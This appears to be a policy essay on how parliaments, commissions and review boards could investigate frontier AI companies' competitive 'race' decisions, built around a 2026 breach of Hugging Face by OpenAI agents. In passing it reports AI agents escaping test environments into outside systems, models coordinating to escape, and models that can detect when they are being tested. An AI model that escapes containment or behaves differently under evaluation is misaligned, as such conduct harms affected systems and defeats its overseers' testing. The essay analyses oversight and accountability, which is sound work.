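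One of Hawley's questions was why OpenAI kept testing after it saw evidence of rogue behaviour. This is the closest any American investigator is known to have come to asking about a race decision, because OpenAI might truthfully answer that stopping would have let rivals catch up. But the answer might equally be that nobody senior understood what was happening. Press accounts of the letter do not mention any question about rivals.

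According to Business Standard's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026), an OpenAI spokesman replied that the company had investigated extensively and published a detailed report. Neither side appears to have published answers to the 16 questions. Hawley's letter was a request, not a subpoena, and his subcommittee has no duty to publish findings. He will also lose the chair when Democrats take control of the Senate on 3 January 2027, so OpenAI could outlast his investigation by answering slowly. A Democratic successor might continue it, since two Democratic senators, Chris Van Hollen and Richard Blumenthal, also wrote to Altman about the breach around the same time.

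Members of the minority party in Congress can do little more than write letters, because an individual member has no subpoena power. Each chamber gives that power to its committees, whose rules generally let the chair or a majority of members use it. The party that controls the chamber supplies both the chair and the majority. Holding a witness in contempt also takes a majority vote, so the minority cannot punish a witness who refuses to comply.

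House Democrats ran into this limit in August. They sent OpenAI 23 questions, due by 24 August, and wanted the heads of AI companies to testify under oath. *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that only the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, could make that happen. The Democrats had also asked for internal logs of the breach, and OpenAI supplied some of them a week late.

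Johnson was already resisting emergency legislation. He told CNN in September that if Congress rushed to regulate AI "we will lose the race to China", according to The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*. He was talking about regulation, not hearings, but anyone who wanted to block an inquiry could make the same argument. He did want Congress to meet AI executives, though that is much less demanding than putting them under oath.

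### What the new majority can do

The elections of 3 November changed who will hold these powers. Democrats won at least 250 seats in the House and at least 54 in the Senate, according to an early count in National Law Review's *Congressional Oversight Following the Midterm Elections*. Under the House Oversight Committee's current rules, its chair needs only to consult the committee's senior member from the other party before issuing a subpoena. The expected chair, Robert Garcia of California, has said his staff have been preparing for months.

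Other Democrats have already named AI executives as targets. Greg Casar, who leads the House progressives, said they "should be called to testify under oath". Senator Ed Markey told technology executives they would need to "plant new forests" for all the subpoenas, according to Arab News' *Silicon Valley faces Democratic reckoning after betting on Trump*.

Congress can start an investigation much more easily than it can pass a law. A bill needs the president's signature, or enough votes to override his veto, and most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate. A committee chair can send a subpoena without the president's approval or 60 Senate votes. Trump could still make enforcement harder, because a chamber that wants a defiant witness prosecuted must rely on his Justice Department. The chamber could sue the witness instead, but that takes time.

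AI executives would probably comply with a House inquiry. The heads of Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google testified to a House committee about their market power in 2020, and the committee's staff published a report of about 450 pages that quoted the companies' internal documents. This precedent is encouraging because it shows that a House majority can obtain and publish private firms' reasoning about their competitors.

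However, the Democrats' announced plans focus on other subjects. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) contains a running list of what lawmakers say they will investigate. The latest entries, from late November, were mostly about Nvidia, which makes the chips used to train AI models. Nvidia's board had just reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive, and members of both parties wanted to know what part the administration had played in his return. They also asked whether the company had complied with export controls, the American rules that restrict chip sales to China and some other countries. Three House committees had arranged to interview Huang on 1 December.

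The Nvidia investigation could produce evidence for judging a decision to race, though it doesn't examine one. Companies and politicians justify racing by pointing to how close China is, which depends partly on how many advanced chips Chinese developers have obtained. If investigators found that large numbers had reached China, the threat would look more serious. They would also have reason to ask whether American companies and officials had helped create that threat.

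National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* forecasts hearings on AI developers in early 2027, covering safety incidents, model testing, competition and data practices. House Democratic committee leaders have already asked five frontier AI companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours. In September, House Democrats were also considering a select committee on AI if they won, according to Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*. Democrats would normally settle this in January, when the new House adopts its rules, and by late November there was no sign that they had decided to create the committee.

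### The European Commission

The European Commission, the EU's executive, has powers written specifically for AI companies. On 2 August 2026 its AI Office gained the power to enforce the AI Act, the EU's main law on the technology, against companies that make general-purpose models. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. It asked leading developers about security, testing by outside experts, and monitoring of models after release, and it asked more than 30 companies about copyright and training data.

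The Commission can fine a company that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers are not enough, it can conduct its own evaluation of the model. That would help an inquiry establish how dangerous the model was without relying largely on the company's own tests.

On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about their incidents. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the companies had reported incidents as the law requires. But her officials still lacked an overall picture, and wanted to know how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe and which models had caused them. She admitted that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and said that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents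 were doing. If nobody at a company noticed an incident, the Commission cannot get a record of it by demanding documents.

Some news outlets reported in October that the Commission had opened an investigation. Virkkunen's remarks in November suggest that it had not yet formally opened one, since she said the Commission usually requests information first and could then open an investigation.

The companies may also challenge the Commission's authority. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act covers only models already on the market, and OpenAI said that the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was an internal research model it never meant to release. A Commission official answered that the rules do not apply during testing but do apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. This reading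 is sensible for an escaped agent, but it would not help much with a decision to train a larger model. Companies make such decisions months before release, when nothing has escaped and there is no product to regulate.

The Commission does not have to publish the companies' answers, and the AI Act requires it to protect their trade secrets. Its inquiries could lead to a fine or an order to change a practice without the public learning much about why a company acted as it did.

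### Australia

In June, OpenAI's agents breached a statistics portal used by Services Australia, the government's social services agency. OpenAI learned of the breach in August, but the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said it did not notify him until 10 September, when it sent its findings to a general government inbox. This account comes from Johnson (2026), *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*.

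Australia's parliamentary hearings let politicians question the companies in public. South Australia also has a royal commission on AI, which is due to report by July 2027. A royal commission is the Australian counterpart of a British statutory inquiry. The government appoints the commissioners and writes their terms of reference, and the commissioners can summon witnesses and documents. Of the investigations now under way, the South Australian commission is closest in form to the precedents.

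The main difficulty for a commission in Adelaide will be getting testimony from overseas. American companies made the important decisions in the United States, and an Australian state cannot easily compel an executive in California to testify. The Grenfell inquiry had the same problem with Arconic's employees in France. The commission could still examine what the companies told Australian ministers and customers, and invite executives to testify.

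### The White House accord

The Trump administration prefers to let the companies police themselves. In August, it introduced a voluntary security review of advanced models before their release. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. It is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

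An auditor working under a voluntary agreement can give a company useful criticism but cannot force it to answer, and the public may never see the results. In Bovens's terms, the company explains its conduct and may face questions, but consequences are not assured. The agreement could still help a later inquiry, because an auditor's report written before a disputed release would show what the company knew at the time, if the company kept the report and the inquiry could obtain it.

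### Proposals for new bodies

Most of the proposed new bodies would advise on what to do next. Senator Markey's proposal is the clearest exception. His bill, reported on 24 September, would create a Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations with five members, no more than three of them from one party. The president would appoint them for five-year terms with the Senate's approval. The board could subpoena witnesses and employ engineers and forensic experts. It would investigate hacks by AI agents, near misses and gaps in federal oversight.

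The board would review hacks that affect federal computer systems or critical infrastructure. Hugging Face is a private company and its systems might not count as either, so the board might have been unable to investigate the breach that prompted much of the concern. Like the rules for accident investigators, Markey's bill would also bar the board from assigning legal fault or liability.

The board might still be able to examine race decisions under that restriction. Accident investigators often ask why an organisation was in a hurry. The board that investigated the 2003 loss of the space shuttle Columbia, for instance, looked closely at schedule pressure at NASA. An AI board could likewise find that a company had shortened its safety checks to keep pace with a rival. But it would investigate only after a hack or a near miss, and would have no obvious reason to examine a risky release that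 caused neither.

Baird (2026), in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, proposes a commission that would make its first report within six months. She was senior counsellor for technology to Gina Raimondo, President Biden's commerce secretary, and cites the 9/11 Commission as a precedent. She wants it to answer four questions:

- What is the federal government's role, and what capabilities does it need?
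- What are the responsibilities of companies that develop or use AI, and how should the government enforce them?
- How should developers, agencies and allied countries share information about risks?
- Which international agreements are most urgent, including with China?

All four questions are about policy. The 9/11 Commission also had to establish what had happened, a task Baird's plan leaves out. She has a reasonable case for this, since Congress may need to legislate before anyone could finish a full investigation. Her commission would include AI developers, which makes sense for a body that gives technical advice but would be hard to defend if the commission had to judge those developers' past decisions.

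Advice alone may also achieve little. In 2024 a bipartisan group of senators recommended in a report spending at least $32 billion over three years to develop AI and put safeguards around it. Business Standard noted that Congress did little to follow it up.

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank where Baird is a senior fellow, has proposed a joint select committee with members from both houses of Congress. Its paper *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* presents the committee as the best way to act on automated AI research and development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. The proposal concerns a future danger, so the committee would focus mainly on policy. But Congress could also give it subpoena power and ask it to find out how far companies have already automated their research, and why they chose to.

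Other proposals would regulate the companies without first investigating them. One bipartisan House bill would require developers to keep the ability to suspend or shut down their most powerful systems. Senator Bernie Sanders wants to ban superintelligent AI and to pause advanced development until a regulator has set safety rules. According to National Law Review, the need for 60 votes in the Senate favours bipartisan measures, such as the FRONTIER Act. Such a law would set some of the companies' future obligations without determining whether their earlier decisions were justified.

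### Is anyone investigating the race itself?

No American or European investigator is known to be examining AI companies' decisions to race. Current investigations deal with incidents, consumer harm, compliance with the AI Act and the sale of chips. They bear mostly on the last of the five questions set out earlier, whether companies foresaw the harm and limited it. There is no sign that anyone is using legal powers to find out what OpenAI or Anthropic privately believed about their rivals, or whether either tried to agree on joint limits before taking a risk alone.

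Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both companies, resigned from Anthropic in September and said publicly that the companies cared more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety. His resignation alarmed members of Congress and helped prompt a burst of proposals. But a hack is easier to investigate than a charge like Coxon's, because a hack has a date and a victim and may have broken a law. The FTC and the Commission can act only within their statutes, and neither has a statute about racing.

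Congress has more freedom, because its committees can investigate any subject on which it might legislate, and a company's reasons for risking the public's safety would qualify. From January, the Democratic majority could ask for board papers on a particular release as readily as for logs of a breach, and would not need Trump's consent. But the Democrats fought an election partly on AI, so they may not be the right people to judge the answers.

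## Who should appoint an AI inquiry, when, and with what powers?

An AI inquiry would have to examine governments as well as companies. American officials have encouraged the race and have used the fear of losing it to argue against regulation. The people with the power to appoint an inquiry may therefore have a stake in what it finds.

### Who should choose the members?

In Britain, under the *Inquiries Act 2005*, a minister decides whether to hold a statutory inquiry, appoints every member and writes the terms of reference after consulting the chair. The minister must inform Parliament but does not need its approval. The minister can later change the terms, suspend the inquiry until a trial or another investigation finishes, or end it before it reports. Nobody may sit on the panel if a direct interest in the subject, or close ties to an interested party, could reasonably be thought to affect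 its impartiality, but the Act sets no such test for the minister who appoints the panel.

There was significant concern about ministers' powers before the Act came into force, according to Local Government Lawyer, but the Act was meant to address a real problem with the length and cost of inquiries. The Bloody Sunday Inquiry, which investigated how British soldiers shot civil rights marchers in 1972, eventually took 12 years and cost £192 million.

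An inquiry set up by a minister can still criticise the government that created it. Boris Johnson announced the Covid inquiry in 2021, when he was prime minister, and its chair later found that his government had locked the country down too late. She could make that finding because the inquiry's terms of reference covered the government's response to the pandemic. A minister setting up an AI inquiry could appoint an excellent judge but ask her to examine only the companies' safety lapses, which would leave out anything ministers had done to encourage the race.

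An American president can appoint a commission by executive order but needs Congress to give it subpoena power. If President Trump appointed one on AI, he would be choosing the people who test his own argument for staying ahead in the AI race.

Congress can investigate without him, but its members have interests too. AI companies and their executives spent heavily on the 2026 elections. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict state regulation of AI. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side. Many members of an AI committee could therefore have won their seats in races where one company's money was spent for or against them.

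If both parties appointed the members, as they did for the 9/11 Commission, neither could control the result. The panel could still be unbalanced on this subject, because politicians in both parties argue that the United States must stay ahead of China. Five Republicans and five Democrats could all accept the premise they were supposed to test. The British Act has a better rule, which requires the minister to consider whether a panel is balanced given its terms of reference. For an AI inquiry, that would mean including people who disagree about how dangerous losing the race would be.

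Trump could also veto a law creating an independent commission. The House could instead set up a select committee by itself and give each party half the seats, as it does on its ethics committee. Democrats would give up the advantage of their majority, but Republicans could easily dismiss a report that only Democrats had signed.

An evenly divided committee might never agree on a subpoena. In Germany, a quarter of the members of parliament can force it to set up a committee of inquiry, and a quarter of that committee can insist on hearing particular evidence. A similar rule in the House would let either party call a witness the other wanted to protect.

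Several governments could also appoint an inquiry together. In 2004 the United Nations appointed Paul Volcker, a former head of the Federal Reserve, to investigate corruption in the programme that let Iraq sell oil to buy food and medicine. His committee could not compel testimony and relied on governments and companies to cooperate. It still reported in 2005 that more than 2,000 companies had apparently made illicit payments to Saddam Hussein's government.

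An international panel would depend less on any one government, and it could compare what each government had told its public about the others. But it would need the American and Chinese governments to open their files, which neither is likely to do. Allied countries could more easily hold separate inquiries, each with its own legal powers, and exchange evidence. The British Act allows joint inquiries, but only by ministers within the United Kingdom.

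While Trump is president, an evenly divided committee of Congress looks like the best available body to investigate decisions by American companies and officials. An independent commission would be better protected from elections, and would be preferable if Trump would sign the law creating it and let someone else choose the chairman.

### Experts with ties to the companies

Many of the people who understand frontier AI best have worked for the companies that build it, own their shares, or do research that the companies pay for. A workable set of rules would separate those who judge from those who advise:

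- Members who vote on the findings should own no shares or options in an AI developer or its main investors and suppliers. They should not have worked for one, or taken its money, in the previous five years.
- They should not have taken part in a decision under examination, or publicly defended or condemned it.
- Technical advisers may come from the companies but should publish their ties, sell their shares and have no vote.
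- Members and senior staff should not take a job with a developer for two years after the final report.

How long the periods should be is a matter of judgement. The rules should apply equally to people paid by groups that campaign for a halt to AI development, since they also have an interest in the verdict. British law already allows technical advisers, whom it calls assessors. The minister can appoint them before an inquiry begins, and the chair can appoint them once it is under way.

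Members with a conflict of interest often stand aside from the part of an investigation that concerns their employer. When the US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and industry experts, investigated Microsoft, its deputy chair took no part because she worked for Google. This would work less well in an AI inquiry, because companies blame their rivals for the decisions they make in the race, so an expert from any leading company would have an interest in almost every case.

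Strict rules can also exclude insiders who have useful information. President Reagan's commission on the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger included Sally Ride, an astronaut still employed by NASA. Another member, General Donald Kutyna, said many years later that Ride had quietly handed him a NASA document showing that the rubber seals in the shuttle's rockets stiffened in the cold. To protect her, he gave only a hint to the physicist Richard Feynman, who then demonstrated the fault at a public hearing with a piece of rubber and a glass of iced water.

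The rules above would have kept Ride off the commission, which might then have taken longer to find the document. But she apparently felt unable to raise the matter herself, while Feynman, who did not depend on NASA for his career, could. An AI inquiry needs advisers who know which internal papers to ask for, and members who can act on what they find without risking their careers.

### Compelling evidence in Britain

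The chair of a British statutory inquiry can order people to testify, including on oath, and to hand over documents. The official notes to the *Inquiries Act 2005* say that most requests will be informal, because the vast majority of people asked by earlier inquiries had complied. Disobeying a formal order can bring up to 51 weeks in prison and a £1,000 fine. The fine would be too small to matter to an AI company, but the chair can also ask the High Court to enforce the order, and the court can punish defiance much more severely.

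It is also an offence to destroy or hide a document that the panel would probably want, but only while the inquiry is under way. A company that expected an inquiry could delete its messages beforehand without breaking this rule, though it might break others.

A court case in 2023 made the extent of these powers clearer. Baroness Hallett, the chair of the Covid inquiry, had ordered the Cabinet Office to produce complete WhatsApp messages from Johnson and his adviser Henry Cook, along with Johnson's diaries and 24 of his notebooks. The Cabinet Office had blacked out about a third of the messages, which it considered "unambiguously irrelevant". It went to court, arguing that Hallett could not lawfully demand material irrelevant to her inquiry. Johnson sided with Hallett and offered to provide everything.

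The Cabinet Office weakened its case by first marking as irrelevant some exchanges between Johnson and his advisers about how the police were enforcing Covid rules at demonstrations after the murder of Sarah Everard. By the time Hallett ruled on its objection, it had accepted that they were relevant. Hallett argued that the holder of a document can never judge its relevance as well as the inquiry can, and Dingemans and Garnham (2023), in *Cabinet Off v Chair of UK Covid 19 Inquiry*, noted that only the chair knows which lines of inquiry she is pursuing.

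The two judges upheld Hallett's order. They held that an inquiry may "fish" for documents, meaning it may make informed but speculative requests, and that some irrelevant papers will inevitably turn up. Someone who objects to handing over a document can ask the chair to look at it and judge whether it is relevant. If she agrees that it is irrelevant, she must return it. If she disagrees and the holder still refuses to hand it over, the High Court decides.

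The judges ruled ten weeks after Hallett issued the order, and the Cabinet Office said it would not appeal, according to Mondaq's *Divisional Court rules in favour of Covid-19 Inquiry Chair*. An AI company could try the same argument. Its lawyers might think a conversation about a competitor's launch date was irrelevant to safety testing, even if it explained why managers had cut the testing short. An inquiry could insist on reading the conversation if its terms of reference covered competition.

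### A duty to volunteer evidence

The Public Office (Accountability) Bill, known as the Hillsborough Law, would give British officials a duty of candour. They would have to tell an inquiry, without being asked, that they held relevant information, and then give whatever help it required. The Ministry of Justice's *Public Office (Accountability) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2026) confirm that the duty would cover non-statutory inquiries set up by ministers. It would therefore have applied to witnesses before Chilcot's panel.

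Breaking the duty in a deliberate attempt to obstruct an inquiry would be a crime. Reckless obstruction would also be a crime once the inquiry had told someone what to provide. A similar American law would have made it much harder for the CIA to justify not disclosing its interrogation tapes on the grounds that the 9/11 Commission had not specifically asked for them. The duty would cover Britain's intelligence services, but AP reported that they could use a "secure process" for information affecting national security.

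According to Mondaq's *The Hillsborough Law Bill*, the same duty could extend to private companies working directly under contract to a public authority, and to those with health and safety responsibilities connected to the incident. If a hospital bought an AI system that harmed patients, the supplier might have to come forward with what it knew. The duty probably wouldn't cover a company's decision to train a model for general sale, so an AI inquiry would need its own rule for that. The bill would also keep existing protections for legal advice and against self-incrimination.

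The House of Commons passed the bill in July 2026, and the Lords were expected to approve it within weeks. According to UK Parliament's *Public Office (Accountability) Bill*, it was still in the Lords on 26 November.

### Compelling evidence in the United States

A committee of Congress can issue a subpoena within a day, but may wait years for a witness who resists to obey it. Defying a subpoena is contempt of Congress, which carries up to a year in prison. Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, ignored a September 2021 subpoena from the House committee investigating the attack on the Capitol. A jury convicted him in July 2022, and he went to prison in July 2024, 18 months after the committee closed. The case may have frightened other witnesses into cooperating, but the committee never got Bannon's evidence.

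Lawsuits can be just as slow. In April 2019 a House committee subpoenaed Donald McGahn, Trump's former White House counsel. The two sides fought in court until they settled, and McGahn answered questions in June 2021, after Trump had left office.

A company usually has weaker grounds than the government for refusing to hand over records, since it cannot claim executive privilege. In October 2015 a Senate subcommittee subpoenaed the advertising website Backpage for records of how it screened adverts for sex trafficking. Backpage refused, citing freedom of speech. The Senate voted 96 to 0 in March 2016 to take it to court, a judge ordered it to comply in August, and the Supreme Court declined to step in that September. In January 2017 the subcommittee, relying largely on the company's own records, reported that Backpage had edited adverts to conceal signs of crime. The dispute over the subpoena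 lasted almost a year. A similar delay would have taken up more than half the time Congress originally gave the 9/11 Commission.

A congressional committee can grant immunity to a witness who refuses to answer for fear of self-incrimination. This requires a two-thirds vote of the committee's members and a court order, which the Justice Department can delay for a few weeks but cannot veto. Prosecutors may not use the testimony, or any evidence they found because of it, against the witness. This protection is broader than the undertaking at the Grenfell inquiry, which covered only what witnesses said.

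Giving witnesses immunity for their testimony can wreck a later prosecution. Oliver North, a White House aide, testified to Congress under immunity in 1987 about secret arms sales to Iran and the use of the profits to support rebels in Nicaragua. A jury convicted him of three crimes in 1989. An appeals court set the verdict aside because his televised testimony might have influenced witnesses at his trial, and prosecutors had to drop the case.

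An AI inquiry should read a company's documents before offering anyone immunity, since American companies cannot withhold documents on the ground that they are incriminating. It may then need to give immunity only to a few junior employees who can explain what the documents mean. If it offered immunity to a chief executive at the start, it might get a dramatic hearing but learn little that was not already in the documents.

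### What neither country can reach

Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so a British inquiry could question many of its managers and demand its papers. Investigating OpenAI and Anthropic would be harder. They have offices in London, but a British inquiry can demand only documents that the recipient possesses or has a right to possess, and a local office may have no right to its American parent's board minutes. American courts can sometimes order people to give evidence for use in a foreign tribunal, but they might not treat a British inquiry as a tribunal, because it cannot decide anyone's liability.

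Congress could compel most of the important American witnesses, but it would need Google's help to question DeepMind's staff in London. This is a good reason for allied countries to coordinate.

Neither country could force a Chinese developer to cooperate. Under China's Data Security Law of 2021, companies may not give data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without official permission. Even if this rule did not cover a parliamentary inquiry, few Chinese executives would risk testifying without their government's approval. An American subsidiary of a Chinese company would have to answer a subpoena, but it might have no information about how its parent trains models.

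The United States has obtained Chinese corporate records before. For more than a decade, Chinese authorities kept American inspectors from fully examining the audits of Chinese companies listed in New York. Congress passed a law in 2020 that threatened to remove those companies from American stock exchanges, and in 2022 the inspectors got full access. The threat worked because the companies wanted American investors' money. A Chinese AI developer with no American investors or customers would have little to lose by refusing, and the Chinese government would probably guard its plans for frontier AI more closely than a company's accounts.

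### How fast would the subject change?

The Church Committee took about 16 months, the 9/11 Commission 20 and the Chilcot Inquiry 85. Only Chilcot had no deadline.

Researchers often measure progress in AI by the length of the tasks a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long those tasks would take a skilled person. If this length doubled every four months, it would double five times during an inquiry as long as the 9/11 Commission, which lasted about 20 months. If the best model could complete a one-hour task when the inquiry began, the best model at the end could complete a 32-hour task, which is most of a working week.

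This calculation assumes that the trend continues, which it may not. If the doubling time were seven months, the factor would be about 7 instead of 32. Over the 85 months of the Chilcot Inquiry, a four-month doubling time gives a factor of about 2.5 million, which mainly shows that such projections mean little over long periods. A model that could do tasks 32 times as long also would not necessarily be 32 times as dangerous.

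Even so, an inquiry's technical recommendations could be out of date by the time it published them, while its findings about the past would last longer. If a company never asked its rivals to agree to a joint limit in 2025, that will still be true in 2028. An AI inquiry should therefore focus on establishing what happened and leave most of the technical rules to a body that can revise them, such as the commission Baird has proposed.

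A short deadline would help, but it would also reward people who withhold evidence until the inquiry runs out of time. Congress could remove that incentive with a rule that automatically extends the deadline by however long anyone spends fighting a subpoena in court, although a company could still delay the report that way.

### Would an inquiry come too late?

Some of the people who worry most about AI expect the worst outcome to be permanent. If a future system killed most of humanity or took control from it, nobody would be left to hold an inquiry, or the survivors would be unable to act on one. The threat of an inquiry would therefore not deter a leader who expected such an outcome. A leader who expected to win the race outright might also assume he could ignore an inquiry.

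The objection holds for an inquiry that waits for the disaster, but an inquiry can begin earlier. In Britain, a minister can set one up when events are merely "capable of causing" public concern. OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face and Anthropic's abandoned pledge to pause would both qualify. Some AI disasters would also be reversible, and an inquiry into one of those could still prevent something worse.

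Investigating a decision before anyone knows how it will turn out also prevents hindsight from misleading the inquiry's members. However, governments usually create inquiries when bereaved families or angry voters demand them. Without a disaster there may be little pressure to start one, and a company could reasonably complain that it was under investigation for harm that had not happened. A full statutory inquiry into every risky release would be excessive, but there are simpler ways to begin early.

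An AI inquiry could publish interim reports. The chair of a British statutory inquiry may deliver one at any time, and it may contain anything the final report could. Hallett is reporting on the pandemic in parts, and published her first report in July 2024, about two years after her inquiry formally began. An AI inquiry could choose one well-documented decision and report on it within six months. Senator Goldwater objected to the Church Committee's interim report on the grounds that later evidence might overturn its findings, and that objection would apply here too. The panel could reduce this risk by reporting first on what people knew and did, and judging the whole race later.

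Another option is to decide in advance which events will start an investigation. A law could require a preliminary review whenever a developer weakened a published safeguard and gave competition as the reason, or whenever a model escaped from a test environment and got into someone else's systems. No minister would have to decide whether the moment was politically convenient. But a company might avoid a review by describing a weaker safeguard as a routine update. It would be safer to review any substantial weakening and let the reviewers find out the reason. The reviewers would also need the power to close minor cases quickly, since Anthropic alone revised its policy five times between February and July 2026.

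### The Cyber Safety Review Board

Automatic reviews would need a permanent body. The United States had one for serious hacks from 2022 to 2025, the Cyber Safety Review Board. President Joe Biden ordered its creation within the Department of Homeland Security, and its members came from government and industry. It had no subpoena power, so it depended on companies to cooperate.

Its most important report concerned Microsoft. In 2023, hackers linked to China used a digital key they had stolen from the company to read the email of senior American officials, including the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo. The board reported in April 2024, about eight months after it announced the review, that Microsoft could have prevented the attack. It blamed a series of avoidable errors and a company culture that gave security too little priority. It also found that Microsoft had left an inaccurate explanation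 of the theft on its website for months and corrected it only after the board repeatedly asked about it. The next month, Microsoft said it would tie part of its senior executives' pay to progress on security.

This shows that a permanent board can report much faster than the three precedents did and, even without legal powers, can criticise a powerful company. But Microsoft had strong reasons to cooperate, because the government was a major customer and the victims included cabinet-level officials. An AI developer accused of risking a catastrophe for commercial advantage might say as little as possible. The Biden administration asked Congress to give the board limited subpoena power, but Congress never did.

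The board was also too close to the government. A Department of Homeland Security official chaired it. Biden's order had told the board to start with the SolarWinds attack, in which Russian hackers got into several federal agencies, but it studied a software flaw instead and never reviewed SolarWinds.

On 20 January 2025, the day Trump returned to office, the department dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including this board. The board never finished its investigation into how Chinese hackers had broken into American telephone companies. Because the board was created under an executive order, the new administration did not need Congress's permission to dismiss its members.

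Congress took more care with the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates aviation accidents. In 1974 it voted to separate the board completely from the Department of Transportation, because an investigator cannot easily criticise the department it belongs to. A permanent AI board would need the same independence, along with its own budget, fixed terms for its members and subpoena power. Markey's proposed board would have some of these features, but it would act only after a hack or a near miss.

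Unlike a temporary inquiry, a permanent board would also deal with the same few companies year after year, and its staff might hope to work for them. This weakness would make it best suited to short reviews of particular decisions. If a review found evidence that a company or a government had seriously misled the public about the need to race, Congress or a minister could appoint a full inquiry with new members.

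### Sample terms of reference

The terms below are illustrative, and no government has proposed them. They cover officials as well as companies, and include decisions whose makers mentioned rivals only in private.

> The inquiry will examine decisions taken since 1 January 2025 to train, scale or release a frontier AI model, or to relax a safeguard, where those responsible cited rivals' conduct, publicly or privately. It will also examine how governments encouraged these decisions. For each decision, it will determine whether the threat was real and fairly stated, whether action was needed then, whether those responsible tried alternatives, whether the decision could achieve its aim, and whether they foresaw and limited the harm. It will judge them on what they knew and what they should have asked. It may criticise named individuals but not determine legal liability. It will publish interim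 findings within six months and a final report within 18, plus any time lost to litigation over evidence.

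## What evidence would an AI inquiry need, and what could it publish?

An inquiry that asks a company for everything relevant may get more than it can read, as the financial crisis commission did from Goldman Sachs. It would do better to list the decisions it wants to examine and request the papers on each. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that monitors OpenAI's nonprofit parent, has identified several such decisions in the Hugging Face affair. OpenAI's staff had to decide how to test an unreleased model of unknown ability, how to supervise it, what to do when models were coordinating to escape, and how soon to resume testing.

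The table shows which records could answer the five questions for a decision of this kind.

| Question | Records to request | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| **Was the threat real and fairly stated?** | Assessments of rivals; briefings to governments; drafts of public statements | Whether the company gave officials and the public the same estimate it used itself |
| **Was action needed then?** | Release schedules; board papers; messages between executives | Who set the date, and whether it moved after news about a rival |
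| **Were alternatives tried?** | Options papers; letters to rivals and governments; instructions to lobbyists | Whether anyone worked out the cost of a delay or proposed a joint limit |
| **Could the act achieve its aim?** | Strategy papers; records of how the company divided its computing power | What the company meant to do with its lead, and whether it did it |
| **Was the harm foreseen and limited?** | Safety evaluations and every draft of their reports; incident logs; written dissent | Whether warnings grew milder between drafts, and who overruled them |

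Records of how a company used its computing power are valuable because they are harder to embellish than a strategy paper. A company might say it must stay ahead so that it can do safety research on the most capable models. If its safety researchers got 3 per cent of its computing power both before and after it took the lead, the company would have to explain what the lead had achieved. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 partly in protest, told senators in September that Congress should make developers disclose incident logs and the computing power they devote to keeping AI under control.

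Private messages may show doubts that a board paper leaves out, because the person who wants a decision often writes the paper for it. But messages need careful reading, because people also boast and joke in them. An executive who writes "we have to beat them" may not have decided anything.

### Why one company's records are not enough

Each company's claim depends on what its rivals would have done, and the best evidence of that is in the rivals' files. Suppose two companies plan to test a new model for twelve weeks and release it in June. The first hears a false rumour that the second will release in April, so it cuts its testing to four weeks and moves its release to April. The second learns of the new date and does the same.

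The first company's files would show that it sincerely feared its rival was about to release, and by April that fear would be correct. Only the second company's files would show that it had planned to wait until June. An inquiry with both companies' files could conclude that neither had needed to hurry, and that a reliable way to check each other's release dates would have given them eight more weeks of testing. If the second company had planned an April release all along, the first company's claim of necessity would be much stronger.

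An inquiry would have to keep the two companies from reading each other's plans, partly because competition law limits what rivals may share. Senator Hawley told the September hearing that he opposed exempting AI companies from that law. However, a company that faces criticism should be able to see the evidence, which may include a competitor's release schedule. An inquiry could let a company's outside lawyers read a rival's documents if they promise not to reveal the contents to their client, as courts often do in competition cases.

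### Evidence that experts can run again

Chilcot's panel could not try out the options that existed in March 2003. An AI inquiry could repeat some of the tests behind a decision, because an AI model is essentially a very large file of numbers and developers save copies of it during training. If a company kept the version its managers approved, experts could rerun the managers' safety tests. They could also run the tests the managers skipped, which would help show what the company could have found out before it took the risk.

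An inquiry would need earlier versions of a model as well as the final one, along with the software used to test them. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a model shortly before release could not have caught the Hugging Face breach, which arose much earlier in development. The inquiry would also need the training logs and the transcripts of AI agents, which record what each agent did and the reasoning it wrote down as it worked.

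Few people outside the companies can interpret this material. According to The Decoder, METR thinks investigators should be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts or reconstruct the incident, interview staff and search the training data. For the most thorough investigations, METR suggests removing parts of the training data to see how a model's behaviour changes. That requires a lot of computing power, which an inquiry would probably have to get from the company it was investigating.

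A judge or senator could not check such results personally. As a safeguard, two teams could test the same saved model separately, then publicly explain to the inquiry any differences in their results. A failed attempt to reproduce dangerous behaviour would not prove that the model was safe, because models can respond differently to the same instruction and some can detect that they are being tested.

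### What companies should keep

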